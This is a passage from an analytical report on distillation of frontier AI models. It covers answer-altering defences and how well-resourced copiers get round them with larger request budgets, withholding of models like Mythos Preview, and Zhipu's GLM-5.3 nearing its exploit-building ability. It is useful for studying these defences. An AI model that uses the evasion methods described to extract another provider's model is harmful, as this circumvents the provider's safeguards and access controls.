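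Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't stop laggards from using it for advice. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments and internal software and to research new model designs. Only closing the account stops this kind of help, and when Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

### Altering the answers

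A provider could also keep its answers visible but make them less useful for training other models. Companies have already tried this. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code included a measure that inserts fake tool definitions into some programming sessions.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine settings of such defences under the same conditions. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and the student an older Qwen model with 7 billion. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts, Jiang applied one defence at a time to the stored answers, and the student trained on the result. The study has one measure for the harm to copiers and another for the harm to customers:

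$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}} \qquad \mathrm{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A provider wants a low DE, meaning the student learned badly, and a DC near zero, meaning customers noticed nothing. The table shows the strongest setting of each defence, and its last column is calculated from the DC values.

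| Defence | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Mathematics score of the answers customers get (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Rewording every answer | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Making 30 percent of answers wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
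| Removing the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Only one of the 27 combinations of defence and test seriously lowered the student's score. Removing the working cut its mathematics score by more than half but left its programming score intact, which Jiang attributes to code containing its own solution. Making 30 percent of the answers wrong reduced the number of correct mathematics answers customers received by almost a quarter, while the student's score fell by about 2 percent. The student's higher programming scores under some defences are probably noise, as the difference between 91.5 and 93.9 percent is four problems out of 164.

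These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Jiang's ten runs don't include the student before training, so they don't show how much it learned from the teacher. If it learned little, no defence could have lowered its score by much. The fall from 78.4 to 12.6 percent in the last row is also odd, because deleting the working after a model has finished shouldn't make a correct answer wrong. The filter may have damaged the answers, in which case the student trained on worse data than a real provider would have sent. OpenAI and Anthropic let their models reason in full before hiding the trace, so their customers still get equally accurate answers, without the explanation.

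Jiang also assumed a naive copier, which asks each question once and trains on every reply, and described the results as an upper limit on the protection. Libon and colleagues examined this assumption with a different defence, antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. It steers the teacher towards words likely to mislead a student. In its first evaluation, on school mathematics problems, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent but also cut the teacher's by 20 percent.

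Libon and colleagues describe a copier by the number of requests it can make ($Q$), the number of different questions it has ($D$), and what the API lets it send and see. The first evaluation set both $Q$ and $D$ to 5,231. With the same budget, a copier that did some simple processing on its own computers got a better student than in the first evaluation. In that evaluation, training on the altered answers had seemed worse than not training on them at stronger settings. After the processing, training on them helped at every setting where the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of the problems.

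When the copier could make more requests ($Q = 2D$), the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. When the API also offered one extra feature, which some commercial providers allow and others have withdrawn, the student recovered almost fully at all five settings with the larger request budgets. Under the same defence, a student therefore loses 40 percent of its accuracy or only a few percent, depending on how many requests the evaluator assumes.

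A provider can't easily rule out the larger budget, because the defence itself makes honest customers ask more often. If each attempt gives a correct answer with probability $a$, a customer who retries until the answer is right needs

$$\frac{Q}{D} = \frac{1}{a}$$

requests per question on average. At 70 percent accuracy this is about 1.4, and more in practice because hard questions take many attempts. Libon and colleagues found that a copier limited to the requests an honest customer would need recovered nearly everything at the stronger settings. Money is no obstacle either, because the answers are cheap. More requests do increase the chance that the provider notices, so altered answers probably work better alongside strict limits on accounts.

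*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to hinder distillers without harming honest customers at all. A language model chooses each token partly at random, with some tokens more probable than others. The method leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes different accounts share the same random draws when they ask similar questions. Within one account every draw is new, so a customer with a single account gets answers with exactly the usual quality and variety, while a distiller with many accounts gets answers that partly repeat one another.

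In the simplest case, with $K$ accounts making $T$ requests each, the difference between a student's error on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under this defence it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so using 50 accounts reduces it no more than using one, and it is about seven times as large as without the defence. When accounts ask different questions, the effect also depends on how many kinds of question the task involves. The team tested the method on image generators and on language models, with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did worse in image quality, mathematics and programming.

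This is the most promising of the altered-answer defences, since it doesn't make individual answers worse. But it assumes that an honest user has one account. A company whose employees ask similar questions from hundreds of accounts would presumably get matching answers, which matters only if the company wants variety. The criticism by Libon and colleagues also applies, because a result against one kind of copier doesn't predict how the defence would do against one with more resources.

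### Keeping the strongest model off the market

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop exploits, which are working attacks built from security flaws, as one of the main reasons. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, turn them into attack components and combine those into a complete attack. The stated motive was safety, but the restriction also kept the model away from distillers.

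Holding back whole models seems so far to have protected the withheld models themselves from distillation. Since its February disclosure, Anthropic has detected further distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, including Moonshot. All of them targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic detected no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. One case involved a newer model, apparently one of the Fable series, which fits the US agencies' accusation that Moonshot learned from Claude Fable 5.

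OpenAI has also kept a strong mathematics model unreleased. A developer that does this can still publish the model's finished proofs. Rivals can learn from the proofs that a result is within reach and get a little training text, but they can't put their own questions to the model or collect millions of its answers.

A withheld model's abilities can still leak indirectly. Leaders use their internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell, and any skill that passes into the public model becomes available to distillers. So the leader has to choose how much of the private model's ability to put into its products.

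The public baseline also depends on the strongest model that anyone sells, so one developer's restraint doesn't determine it. Epoch AI notes that some people consider OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, a laggard could get similar answers from OpenAI, at least for requests that GPT-5.5's safeguards allow.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

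Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu withheld the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with outside security partners, then released them under an MIT licence. Anyone can now download a model that may match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general sale.

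In September, a US developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this claim without naming the developer. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos Preview, so few outsiders could repeat the comparison. The US standards institute, NIST, made the more modest finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

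Zhipu's own tests, reported by KrASIA, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the stronger successor. On CyberGym, where a model inspects source code to find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Zhipu had an interest in good results, so its weak ExploitBench score is more believable than its strong CyberGym score.

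These findings can all be true. A model could match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still trail Mythos 5, and scores for finding flaws are a poor measure of the ability to exploit them. The findings are also compatible with Epoch AI's index, which places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, because the index averages several cyber skills. Most likely, Zhipu had nearly caught up with Anthropic's spring model in one dangerous skill, but Anthropic already had a stronger model.

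The speed of the change was unexpected. In June, Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on single cyber tasks. AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came out two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that the new model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Zhipu therefore didn't need a larger pretraining run, which is the part of development that a chip shortage affects most.

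Accounts differ on what Zhipu learned from. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports only an attempt to distil from Claude, and says Zhipu did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu mentions only more post-training, which is consistent with the accusation because a developer would use distilled answers at that stage.

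Nobody has accused Zhipu of accessing Mythos Preview, yet it came close to matching that model. There are at least three possible explanations, and each would call for a different response from leaders. Zhipu may have relied mostly on its own reinforcement learning, which the leaders' access rules can't prevent. It may have learned from GPT-5.5, in which case withholding works only if all leaders do it. Or it may have picked up general reasoning ability from Claude and GPT that carried over to hacking. Anthropic supports this last explanation with its own research, in which a model distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about biology or hacking. If that explanation is right, refusing requests for exploits doesn't keep the skill private, and hiding the reasoning matters more. However, Anthropic benefits from this conclusion, and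 only Zhipu knows how GLM-5.3 was trained.

The restricted release probably still gave defenders some extra time. The organisations in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for four to five months before a comparable model was free to download. GLM-5.3 may also have weaker safeguards, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

### What a longer lead costs the leader

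The earlier illustration of a compute gap gives a rough price for Anthropic's October defences. Suppose that losing 5 to 7 percent of its revenue reduces the company's compute by the same share. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the loss sets Anthropic back by

$$12 \cdot \frac{\ln(1/0.95)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.23 \text{ months} \quad \text{to} \quad 12 \cdot \frac{\ln(1/0.93)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.32 \text{ months}$$

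or seven to ten days. In the same illustration, a three-fold saving from distillation was worth almost five months to a laggard. If the defences removed only a tenth of that saving's value, about two weeks, Anthropic's lead would still grow.

This favourable result depends on laggards having no good substitute for Claude. If a laggard switches to Gemini or to open-weight models, it keeps most of its saving and Anthropic still loses the revenue. OpenAI and Google also gain from Anthropic's defences without paying for them, because a laggard with poorer data falls further behind all three, so each leader has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

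Altering the answers does the developer more harm. A developer whose model became 20 percent less accurate, as in the first test of antidistillation sampling, would lose customers to competitors that hadn't changed theirs. In mathematics or programming, losing those customers would probably hurt it more than a rival's copying. Diao and colleagues' method avoids this problem for most customers, so it is the only one in this group that a company in a competitive market would be likely to adopt on a large scale.

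If a leader withholds a model for two months, a laggard that needs it as a teacher falls two months further behind, but every honest customer also waits two months, including hospitals, startups and the security teams that would have used it to repair their own software. The leader can use the model for its own research in the meantime but earns nothing from general sales. If a competitor releases an equally strong model during the delay, the leader loses sales and the laggard gets its teacher anyway.
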